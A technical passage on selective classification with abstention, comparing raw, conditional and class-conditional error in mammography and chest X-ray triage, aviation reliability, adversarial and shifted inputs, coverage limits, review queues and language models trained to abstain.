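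The last column is the class-conditional error for women with cancer. At 70% coverage it is over 9%, although raw error is below 0.1%, because fewer than 1% of the scans belonged to women with a known cancer. As the error gets smaller, reducing it further requires radiologists to read many more scans. Lowering coverage from 90% to 80% sends them about 460 more scans for each screen-detected cancer that the software no longer clears, and lowering it from 70% to 50% sends them about 2,400 more per cancer.

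These figures come from old scans, but a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the approach on women as they attended screening. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* (2026) summarises the results. The software cleared 19,917 of 31,301 examinations, and ordinary double reading found cancer in 11 of those it cleared. Raw error was 0.035%, and conditional error was 0.055%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.09%. These 11 cancers were 4.4% of the 252 found by either reading method. None of these figures include cancers that both methods missed.

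The software-supported method still found more cancers than ordinary double reading (228 versus 198) because radiologists who used the software on the remaining scans detected more. A limit on the classifier's own error does not account for that gain. The method also recalled more women for further tests (5.5% versus 4.8%), an increase that exceeded the trial's predefined limit.

In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, including one of their own. The table shows the three error rates, calculated from their counts for five of the studies.

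| Setting | X-rays | Coverage | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Raw error | Conditional error | Class-conditional error, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, several sites | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 33% |
| UAE, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Russia, preventive examinations | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| Singapore, general hospital | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 | 1.4% | 5.0% | 2.4% |
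| Denmark, hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 | 0.7% | 7.7% | 0.9% |

The three large screening studies have raw errors of 0.1% or less, yet the Indian system cleared a third of the abnormal X-rays. The Danish system cleared fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays in its sample, a good result on the measure that medical studies usually report, but one in 13 of its "normal" labels was wrong. Most of the X-rays in that sample were abnormal. If only 5% had been, and the system had cleared normal and abnormal X-rays at the same rates, about 0.17% of its "normal" labels would have been wrong.

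For Denmark, the review reports that 28% of X-rays were cleared, but its counts imply 8.5%. For Russia, the counts are based on the assumption that every X-ray the software did not clear was truly abnormal, which would mean that 45% of a general population had abnormal X-rays. If the real figure were 10%, the class-conditional error would be 0.5% instead of 0.1%. The raw and conditional errors do not depend on this assumption.

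British law does not yet allow software to report X-rays alone, because a human operator must sign each report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss what would have to change and note that the profession has no agreed definition of "normal". One study excluded even long-standing changes and harmless anatomical variants from "normal", and put X-rays with minor findings in a separate category, "unremarkable". Moving the boundary of "normal" changes both the coverage and the number of mistakes.

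Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the software has cleared, since otherwise nobody would notice its mistakes. Such an audit measures conditional error. If a hospital re-reads 100 cleared X-rays a month and finds no mistake in a year, it can conclude that conditional error is at most 0.25%. At that pace, it would need 25 years without a mistake to show that conditional error is at most 0.01%.

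### Fingerprints and faces

Biometric testers have separate names for error rates with different denominators. A fingerprint or face reader sometimes fails to capture a usable sample, which has the same effect as abstaining. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match, and it includes only usable samples. The false accept rate is the share of all attempts by impostors that succeed, including attempts at which the capture failed. If each person has one attempt and a share F of captures fail,

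false accept rate = (1 − F) × false match rate.

This is the same relation as overall error equals coverage times error among accepted inputs, with 1 − F as the coverage. Both rates are calculated only over impostor attempts. A fingerprint reader that failed to capture half of all fingers would halve its false accept rate without getting any better at telling people apart.

A sample of 250 people gives 31,125 pairs, but comparing them provides weaker evidence of a 0.01% false match rate than the same number of independent comparisons would. Each person appears in 249 pairs, and one face that resembles many others can cause a cluster of false matches. Making 30,000 comparisons with no person in common takes 60,000 people. Biometric testers also use a "rule of 30", under which a test should produce at least 30 mistakes if the estimate is to be within 30% of the true rate with 90% confidence.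 At an error rate of 0.01%, that takes about 300,000 independent comparisons.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has requirements that no such test can verify. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the best-known one, which is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement formally excluded software faults, an exemption Littlewood and Strigini object to.

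The limit applies to failures over all hours of operation, so it resembles a limit on raw error. For a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, the limit is usually on the probability that the system fails when it is needed. This resembles a limit on class-conditional error, because hours in which nothing goes wrong do not count.

By the zero-failure calculation, showing that a system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight for 1,000 aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a target ten times as strict, 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. If a system just met that target, the average wait for a single failure would be over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. To meet it, a flight computer that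 handles ten inputs a second must get fewer than three inputs in 10¹⁵ wrong.

Butler and Finelli also examine two ways of reaching such low failure rates with less testing. In the first, engineers repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Using data from six programs, they calculate that finding the last fault that must be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

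The second is to run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. If each program is wrong on one input in a million and their failures are independent, two of them fail together on about three inputs in 10¹². But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. A system that accepts an input only when two classifiers agree has the same problem. If each classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, both are wrong on 0.01% only if their mistakes are independent. A tester who cannot assume independence has to count the shared mistakes directly, which again takes 30,000 trials.

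Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the observer's beliefs. If an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate sees a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore one half. If a classifier has labeled 30,000 inputs in a row correctly, there is a 50% chance that it will label all of the next 30,000 correctly, and a 95% chance that it will label all of the next 1,600 or so correctly.

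An observer can reach a stronger conclusion only by starting with a stronger belief, and Littlewood and Strigini find little evidence to justify starting with one. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous products, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge. After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the method fails on the next product. A mathematical proof that the software is correct would help more, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

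An image classifier is easier to test than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with only one input a day could be shown to meet their target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A clinic can quickly run a million stored scans through a classifier, provided that they resemble future scans, but it cannot quickly produce a million correct reference labels. Testing ordinary software has a similar limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt now is whether the part of the test that judges each output is reliable.

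## Do the guarantees survive changed or hostile inputs?

Every calibration guarantee described so far assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. A very small error target leaves little room for that assumption to fail. Let η now stand for the share of inputs that somebody replaces with inputs the classifier accepts and labels wrongly. If raw error was e and coverage was c, the new values are

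raw error = (1 − η) × e + η,

coverage = (1 − η) × c + η.

A classifier with 20% coverage and a raw error of 0.1% has a conditional error of 0.5%. With η = 0.1%, raw error roughly doubles to 0.2% and conditional error rises to about 1%. The clinic would hardly notice the change from its rejections, because in a month of 10,000 scans the classifier would accept only about 8 more than usual, and that number already varies by about 40 by chance.

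Conditional error rises by roughly η/c, so a given η raises it more when coverage is low. If the same classifier accepted only 1% of inputs, again with a conditional error of 0.5%, replacing one input in a thousand would raise conditional error to 9.6%.

A change in the input distribution can raise raw error by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the smallest share of inputs that must change to turn one distribution into the other, and each changed input adds at most one mistake. Natural changes usually raise the error by less, because the classifier still gets some of the new inputs right or rejects them. An adversary can come close to the limit. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that anyone who finds a single misclassified input can repeat it.

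### Traffic that changes the rates but not the mistakes

Error rates also change when the extra inputs cause no mistakes. The table starts with the clinic's 10,000 scans, 200 of which show a malignant mass, and adds different kinds of inputs.

| Traffic | Coverage | Raw error | Conditional error | Wrong labels | Malignant scans labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 10,000 scans | 20% | 1% | 5% | 100 | 20% |
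| Plus 10,000 blank images, all rejected | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 100 | 20% |
| Plus 2,000 easy benign scans, all accepted and right | 33% | 0.83% | 2.5% | 100 | 20% |
| Plus 100 copies of one malignant scan labelled benign | 21% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 200 | 47% |

The blank images halve raw error and the easy scans halve conditional error, yet the original patients are no safer in either case.

The distortion does harm if the clinic then loosens its threshold until the raw error reaches its limit again. Suppose that half of all traffic is junk that the classifier rejects, and the genuine inputs follow the uniform example. A raw limit of 1% over all traffic now allows 2% over the genuine inputs. The classifier accepts 28% of the genuine inputs instead of 20%, which raises their conditional error from 5% to 7% and doubles the number of mistakes.

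Junk inputs and repeated scans cannot lower the daily count of wrong decisions, but that count rises when more real patients arrive. Dividing it by the number of protected cases, such as patients with a malignant mass, corrects for this, and junk cannot add to that number. Counting patients instead of scans also keeps copies of one scan from dominating the rate. The clinic still has to find the missed cases, which requires labelled samples or later diagnoses.

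### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a learner can limit its mistakes even when the test inputs are unrelated to the training data. They assume two classes and a fixed function, from a known family of VC dimension d, that gives the correct label for every training and test input. The learner has n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs from any distribution Q. In a stronger version of the result, an adversary who knows the trained classifier may replace any of the test inputs, but the same function still determines their correct labels.

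The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs because each instance of a repeated mistake can look normal alone and suspicious only when grouped with the others. The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h that fits all the training examples. It then searches the family for another classifier that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test set, counting only accepted inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test set, so the search ends within 1/ε rounds.

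When the search stops, the accepted inputs that h mislabels make up at most a fraction ε of the test set. The correct function also fits the training examples, so if h made more mistakes than that, the correct function would disagree with h often enough to keep the search going.

Rejectron also rejects few ordinary inputs. It never rejects a training example, and a rule of limited complexity that accepts every training example is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same source. Unlike the noise-free rule of El-Yaniv and Wiener, Rejectron ignores disagreements that affect few test inputs, so it allows a small error.

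In the version with an adversary, raw error on the test set is at most ε, and with probability at least 1 − δ the share of false rejections is at most

(2d log₂(2n)/ε + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

A false rejection is a rejected test input that the adversary left unchanged. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1%, limiting false rejections to 10% requires about 4.6 million labelled examples and the same number of test inputs.

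The theorem counts an error only when the system accepts the input, because no method can guarantee a minimum coverage on arbitrary inputs. If all the test inputs are hostile, the system should reject nearly all of them, and the few labels it gives may all be wrong.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the separate limit on rejecting ordinary inputs exists to rule out a model that always abstains. The two limits also bound conditional error when only some inputs change, because the rejection rate on test inputs exceeds the rate on ordinary inputs by at most the total variation distance between P and Q. If the system rejects 1% of ordinary inputs and the distance is 40%, coverage is at least 59%, so a raw error of 1% means a conditional error of at most 1.7%.

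Raw error has a further advantage here, because the raw error on a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of the raw errors on each one. A learner that has to handle P and k other distributions can train on an equal mixture of all k + 1 with a target raw error of ε/(k + 1). The raw errors on the individual distributions then add up to at most ε.

Goldwasser and colleagues also ran a small test on handwritten letters. SelectiveNet, trained on lower-case letters, had an error of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 0.81% when half the test images were capitals. When half were near-copies of eight images that another classifier had misread, the reported error was 76.78%. About half of the accepted images in that mixture would be ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet rarely misread, so the 76.78% probably covers only the near-copies. In a simple version of their own method, Goldwasser and colleagues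 trained a second classifier to tell test images from ordinary ones, and rejected images that clearly belonged to the test set. At a suitable threshold, this method had low error in both tests and rejected few ordinary letters.

### What this protection costs

For some families of classifiers, when test inputs can be arbitrary, the raw error on them and the rejection rate on ordinary inputs must add up to at least about √(d/n). When test inputs come from P, ordinary learning achieves an error of about d/n. Making the total ten times smaller for arbitrary inputs therefore takes about 100 times as many labelled examples, compared with ten times as many for the same reduction in ordinary error. Extra unlabelled inputs cannot replace these labelled examples.

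Noise is a greater obstacle to very small targets. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share ν of inputs, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below √(ν/8). When ν is 0.01%, this limit is 0.35%, or 35 times the noise.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the square root by returning to Chow's price t for each rejection. Their learner considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses its rejections to minimise the highest cost that any of them would imply. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per test input is at most

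t × (share of inputs altered) + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For d = 10, a million examples and δ = 5%, the second term is about 0.04%. If an adversary alters 10% of the inputs and t is 5%, the total loss per input is 0.54% of the loss from one mistake. Accepting and mislabelling all the altered inputs would raise it to at least 10%. The learner achieves this by using only the total loss on the test inputs, without separately limiting how many inputs from P it rejects. The result still requires noise-free labels and an unlabelled test set.

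Rejectron is also limited by computation, because it must repeatedly find the classifier in the family with the fewest errors on a given data set, a task that is NP-hard even for some very simple families. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replace this step with a weaker one, learning with one-sided noise, and prove that no weaker step would suffice.

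Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting a whole test set when it looks wrong is no easier than judging inputs one by one. They convert any efficient method for the first task into one for the second. If the method accepts the test set, its classifier is already accurate there. If it rejects the test set, it has distinguished two samples, and many such weak distinctions can be combined into a reliable test for a single input. Both tasks are therefore hard even when a flat boundary separates the classes. An efficient algorithm for arbitrary training distributions would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning DNF, a type of logical formula. For flat boundaries, the obstacle disappears if the learner may request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

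### Hostile inputs in a stream

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model for systems that must decide on each input as it arrives. An adversary may insert any number of inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner never finds out which were inserted, but in the basic version it sees the correct label after each decision. Mistakes count against the learner on every input, while abstentions count only on ordinary ones, since abstaining on a hostile input is the right response.

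Hostile inputs do little damage if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a learner that, over T inputs, makes at most d ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3) mistakes and on average at most two unnecessary abstentions. With d = 10 and a million inputs, that is at most 480 mistakes, or 0.048% of inputs. The learner tracks its remaining uncertainty about the correct function and predicts only if a mistake would reduce that uncertainty by a fixed fraction.

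Without this knowledge, the total number of mistakes and unnecessary abstentions can be much higher. Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that it can reach at least about √T, even for a family with d = 1. Their adversary splits the stream into about √T blocks, only one of which is ordinary data, and the learner can't tell which. Each abstention then has about a 1/√T chance of falling on an ordinary input, and each prediction has a similar chance of being wrong until the block's one positive example appears. Whether the learner abstains or predicts, the losses add up to about √T.

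Blanchard and colleagues determine the full trade-off between mistakes and unnecessary abstentions when an adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Over T inputs, a learner that makes about M mistakes may have to abstain unnecessarily up to about dT/M times, and no learner can improve on this for every family by more than a constant factor. With d = 10 and a million inputs, limiting mistakes to 100 (a raw error of 0.01%) can require around 100,000 abstentions on ordinary inputs, ignoring constants. If the adversary instead reacts to the learner, their guarantee for linear classifiers contains an extra factor of p⁵(log T)⁵, where p is the number of features. With ten features and a million inputs, that factor alone far exceeds the number of inputs.

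### Measured effects of changed data

These theorems assume noise-free labels, and most deployed systems simply apply a threshold to a confidence score. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, measured how well such scores work when the inputs change. They took an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy and added to its test set ordinary images with artificial corruptions and images of objects from classes absent from its training data, for which every label it could give was wrong. The table gives conditional error averaged over all coverages up to 10%.

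| Confidence score | Ordinary images | With corrupted images | With unknown classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two highest raw outputs | 0.16% | 0.24% | 1.04% | 0.34% |
| Largest softmax probability | 3.20% | 4.52% | 13.1% | 5.21% |
| Energy, a score designed to detect unfamiliar inputs | 8.13% | 12.8% | 27.3% | 14.1% |

With unknown classes present, the error for most scores rose almost to its full-coverage level as coverage approached zero. A stricter threshold would then make the accepted labels less reliable. The gap score was far better on these images, but even its error grew more than sixfold. The results in the last column look milder largely because the corrupted set's 950,000 images reduce the share of unknown classes from 26% to under 2%.

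The gap score did not keep its lead on other data. On wildlife photographs that included new locations, its average error up to 10% coverage was 1.84%, against 1.38% for softmax. On product reviews that included new users, it was 1.83%, against 1.88% for softmax. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that the gap to an ideal ranking grows as the data change more, in tests that included cancer images from a different hospital.

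A statistical certificate can fail when the inputs change. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) used an exact binomial test to certify a 10% limit on error among accepted inputs, allowing a 10% chance of failure. Their simulated data had six groups of differing difficulty. When the calibration and test sets both contained all six groups, error exceeded the limit in none of 100 runs. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 27 of 100. Using the strictest threshold required by any calibration group cut this to one run, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%.

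Zhou and Wang found a similar pattern in a detector of AI-generated images with a 20% limit. No runs exceeded the limit when the test set included fakes from at most one of the three hardest image generators, but 21% did with two and all did with three. An overall failure rate is therefore little help in predicting whether the next deployment will exceed the limit, because that depends on its particular mix of generators.

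If only the mix of inputs changes, a designer can reweight the calibration examples to match the new mix. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies when this can certify both a limit on error among accepted inputs and a minimum coverage. The designer needs labelled examples from the old source to certify the error limit, but can check coverage with unlabelled inputs from the new one. If the designer knows only the maximum factor by which any input has become more common, they cannot in general certify both limits, however large the samples.

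The method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it had the exact weights, but only 8 when it had to estimate them. It broke no limits in either case, while a method that ignored the uncertainty broke them significantly often in 662 settings. When a question-answering system was moved from Wikipedia passages to news articles in another test, the first method issued no certificate, and a later analysis estimated that the achievable coverage was below the required minimum.

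### People who respond to the rule

People sometimes change their inputs to get a particular label, as when a job applicant rewrites a CV to pass an automatic filter. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models an organisation that announces its rule first. People can then alter their inputs, at a cost, without changing their true qualifications.

In their worked example, each person's true score lies uniformly between −2 and 2, and those above 0 are qualified. Everyone wants an accepted positive label and will move their visible score by up to K to get it, where K is larger when scores are easier to change. If the classifier never abstains, unqualified people within K of the boundary move up to 0 and pass. With K = 1, they make up 25% of the population.

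The organisation can instead abstain on visible scores between −T and T. With K = 1 and T = 1, no unqualified person can feasibly reach the accepted range. Raw error falls from 25% to zero, and coverage is 75%. If an abstention counts as 0.3 of a mistake, the average loss drops from 0.25 to 0.075. However, qualified people with scores between 0 and 1 must now also alter their visible scores, and the paper's measure of manipulation excludes this burden.

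Abstention can also encourage gaming when inputs are easy to alter. With K = 3.5 and the same penalty for abstaining, the best threshold is T = 2. The share of people who pass without being qualified falls from 50% to 37.5%, but those who still pass have to alter their inputs much more, so total alteration by unqualified people roughly doubles. Above K = 4, everyone can reach the accepted range and abstention no longer reduces the organisation's loss.

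Alkarmi and colleagues prove more generally that the best abstention rule never leaves the organisation worse off, since it could always choose not to abstain. This guarantee applies to a rule chosen with people's responses in mind, not to a threshold calibrated on honest inputs. In the worked case, a classifier that labels everyone and makes no mistakes on honest scores mislabels a quarter of people once they respond with K = 1.

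## When is it better to fix the coverage and minimise the error?

Gangrade and colleagues limit the error because they want very small error rates, but they concede in a footnote that a limit on coverage may suit some settings better and that the choice depends on the problem. A hospital with two specialists can read only so many rejected scans a day, so it can set a minimum coverage c₀ and minimise the error.

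### Why raw and conditional error agree at a fixed coverage

If two rules both have coverage of exactly c₀, each rule's raw error is its conditional error times c₀, so both measures rank the rules the same way.

When coverage must be at least c₀, some rule with coverage of exactly c₀ does at least as well as any rule with higher coverage, on either measure of error. This is because randomly rejecting accepted inputs until coverage falls from c to c₀ leaves conditional error unchanged and multiplies raw error by c₀/c. Among rules with coverage c₀, the two measures rank rules in the same order, so a rule that minimises raw error always minimises conditional error.

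When there are ties, a rule with the lowest conditional error may not have the lowest raw error. For example, if every scan had a local error of 0.5%, every rule would have the same conditional error, but only those with coverage of exactly c₀ would have the lowest raw error.

The choice between raw and conditional error thus matters only when the designer limits the error. The choice to use class-conditional error matters even when coverage is fixed, because two rules can have the same coverage and make 100 mistakes each, while one mislabels 40 malignant scans and the other 10.

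### Where a coverage limit fits

Fixing the coverage is most clearly better when the number of reviewers is fixed. It also suits a system that has a duty to answer most cases. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) treats the target coverage as a guaranteed minimum number of predictions, which limits how many cases can be rejected. Its method divides the rejections between uncertain predictions and predictions that look discriminatory, using a separate confidence threshold for each group. If a prediction is both uncertain and apparently unfair, the system reverses the label without sending the case to a reviewer, which saves the reviewer's time but gives up the human check.

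A coverage limit also helps when nobody can defend a particular error target, or when there are too few labels to verify one. A clinic that sees no mistakes on 300 labelled scans can show only that the error is at most 1%. But it may have thousands of unlabelled scans, which are enough to set the coverage.

### Setting the coverage without labels

Under the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues, the threshold for a minimum coverage is a quantile of r(x). For 95% coverage, it is the value that r(x) falls below for 95% of inputs. The designer can find it by ranking the inputs, without knowing their correct labels. In practice, the designer runs the classifier on held-out inputs and sets the cut-off at the fifth percentile of the confidence scores. Pugnana and colleagues call this procedure coverage calibration.

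With 10,000 unlabelled inputs, the standard error of the resulting coverage is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000) = 0.22 percentage points.

Measuring a 7% error among accepted inputs equally precisely would take nearly 14,000 reference labels.

The threshold for a target coverage must be set on inputs the network has not seen in training. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) set a softmax threshold for 95% coverage on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the classifier accepted only 82.3% of the test images. Networks tend to be more confident on images they have already seen, so the threshold was too strict for new ones. If rejected images went to human reviewers, they would have received three and a half times as many as planned. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by resetting the threshold on held-out images. With 10,000 held-out images, their formula puts the true coverage within 1.4 percentage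 points of the target with 95% confidence.

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* proposes a similar division of labour for two classes. Its classifier estimates P(Y=1|x) from labelled examples by dividing the input space into small cubes and counting the classes in each. It then rejects the inputs whose estimate is closest to one half, and uses m unlabelled inputs to decide how wide this band can be. To keep the abstention rate within its limit with high probability, the method allows a slack of √(72 ln(4m)/m). For 10,000 inputs that is 28 percentage points, so a classifier allowed to reject 5% could not safely reject anything. The slack falls below 5 points only at about 410,000 inputs. The formula is very conservative, and the ordinary standard error is a better guide to what a designer should expect.

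### Training a network for one coverage

A designer who knows the coverage in advance can also train the model for it. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students answer only five of ten questions. A student who studies just the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies all ten.

SelectiveNet has one output for the label and another, between 0 and 1, for whether to accept the input. Its selective loss is

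loss on accepted inputs + λ × max(0, c₀ − c)²,

where the first term divides by coverage, and c is the average of the acceptance output. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, so a shortfall of five points adds 0.08 to the loss. On its own, this loss would let the network neglect the hard images before it had learned basic visual features. They therefore gave the network a third output that learns to label every training image, and gave it half the weight in training.

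On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's error among accepted inputs was 4.16% at 95% coverage and 0.32% at 70%, compared with 4.55% and 0.42% for a softmax threshold on an ordinary network. Later experiments by Gangrade and colleagues only partly confirmed this advantage.

| Data set | Target coverage | One-sided prediction | Softmax threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 9.74% | 9.58% | 11.07% | 10.81% |
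| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 6.98% | 8.74% | 8.34% | 8.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 4.67% | 6.52% | 6.45% | 6.14% |
| SVHN | 100% | 4.27% | 3.86% | 4.27% | 4.03% |
| SVHN | 95% | 1.83% | 1.86% | 2.53% | 2.05% |
| SVHN | 90% | 1.01% | 1.04% | 1.31% | 1.06% |
| Cats & Dogs | 100% | 5.93% | 5.72% | 7.36% | 6.16% |
| Cats & Dogs | 95% | 2.97% | 3.46% | 5.10% | 4.28% |
| Cats & Dogs | 90% | 1.74% | 2.28% | 3.30% | 2.50% |

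The figures are raw errors. At 100% coverage, the ordinary network had the lowest error on all three data sets. Gangrade and colleagues expected this because the network is trained for exactly that task. Below 100%, one-sided prediction had the lowest error everywhere, though by only 0.03 points on SVHN. This surprised them because they had designed the method for small error targets.

On CIFAR-10, part of the lead over softmax thresholding may come from an unusually weak baseline. Softmax thresholding uses the same network at every coverage, so the fall from 958 mistakes to 874 means that only 84 of the roughly 480 images it rejected were misclassified. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment, which used a different network, about half of the least confident 5% of predictions were wrong. Gangrade and colleagues also note the odd shape of the softmax curve near full coverage but do not explain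 it.

### What a staffing limit costs

Suppose 10,000 images like those in CIFAR-10 arrive each day and reviewers can check about 500, which implies 95% coverage. One-sided prediction sends 490 images to review and mislabels 698, a raw error of 6.98%. To meet a raw error target of 0.5%, it would send 3,590 images to review and mislabel 51. The reviewers would fall more than 3,000 images further behind every day.

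A better confidence score could not close this gap. The ordinary network mislabels 958 images at full coverage, so reviewing 500 images would leave at least 458 mistakes, a raw error of 4.6%.

The figures can also be used to estimate the value of more reviewers. If each mistake cost $2,000 and each review $100, as in the clinic, the 95% policy would cost about $1.45 million a day and the 0.5% target about $460,000, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes. Going from 95% to 90% coverage takes only 2.2 more reviews per mistake avoided, and up to 20 would be worth paying for. Fixing coverage makes sense while the number of reviewers is fixed, but the organisation may do better to hire more.

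### Comparing language models at the same coverage

Comparing systems at equal coverage avoids the choice between raw and conditional error. Zhang and colleagues compared a confidence threshold with TruthRL and two other methods that train language models to abstain. Each trained model has only one coverage, so they adjusted the threshold to match it.

They also tested their own two-step method, TAPS, which first trains the model only to answer correctly and then applies the threshold. The table gives conditional error averaged over three open models (7 to 8 billion parameters each) and three sets of factual questions. The confidence score comes from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Coverage differs between rows, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

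| Abstention training method | Model trained to abstain | Threshold on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS's lead over TruthRL is small and uneven. Across three settings of TruthRL's reward for abstaining, TAPS had the lower error in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average error was 1.5 points lower. That whole advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where TAPS's error was 5 points lower. On the other two models it was 0.3 points higher.

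For an operator with a staffing limit, control over coverage may matter more than such differences. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with each of the three rewards, and in eight of nine cases its coverage changed by less than five points. On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B answered 19.0%, 20.1% and 20.3% under the three rewards. An operator with enough staff to review half the questions would have no obvious way to make this model answer the other half. With a threshold, the operator could set any coverage.

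### Queues and fallible reviewers

A coverage target based on reviewers' average capacity leaves no slack for random variation in the workload. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) models review as a queue, which stays finite only if rejected cases arrive more slowly than reviewers can clear them. If the team works like a single reviewer who clears an average of 500 cases a day, about 8 cases are waiting on average when 450 arrive per day, but 98 when 495 arrive. At 500, the backlog has no stable average. The 95% target in the staffing example is therefore slightly too low. An operator who can wait until the end of the day could instead rank the whole batch and send exactly the 500 least confident cases.

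The same paper proposes loosening the error allowance whenever the abstention rate exceeds what reviewers can handle. This keeps the review queue manageable, but the allowance then no longer limits the error, and the operator is in effect fixing the coverage instead.

A more flexible policy lets the threshold depend on the backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that either answers a question or passes it to an expert who is always right. They prove that the best policy rejects an input when its local error exceeds

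t = (cost of a review + expected extra waiting cost) / cost of a wrong answer.

This is Chow's penalty for a rejection plus a penalty for congestion. As the queue grows, each additional rejection delays more cases, so t rises and the system answers more questions itself. In the experiments, one question arrives per round and the expert finishes a case in 35% of rounds, so long-run coverage cannot fall much below 65%. With the penalties used there, t is at least 31% even when the queue is empty.

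*Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who check AI drafts. When reviewers are busy, more drafts should go out unchecked, but fewer should if an undetected mistake would be serious.

In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the system receives the correct answer only for questions it rejects. If it overestimates accuracy at some confidence level, it stops sending those questions to the expert and gets no more labels to correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious estimate of accuracy at each level, so it sends questions at uncertain levels to the expert until it has enough labels. This mattered most on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They measured confidence by asking the model each question 20 times, and even when all 20 answers agreed, accuracy was only 79% for one model and 68% for another. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the probability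 of being correct had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of their best algorithm. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, this policy was competitive with their basic algorithm.

Reviewers also make mistakes, so the order in which they should get cases changes. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) consider a fixed division of work, such as 90% for a model and 10% for a person. They prove that the person should get the cases where human accuracy exceeds the model's by the most. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 40% of murky scans and the specialist on 35%, while for another type of scan the figures are 20% and 2%. A rule that minimises the classifier's own error would send the murky scans to the specialist. Sending 100 of them avoids 5 mistakes, but sending 100 of the other type avoids 18.

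### When the inputs get harder

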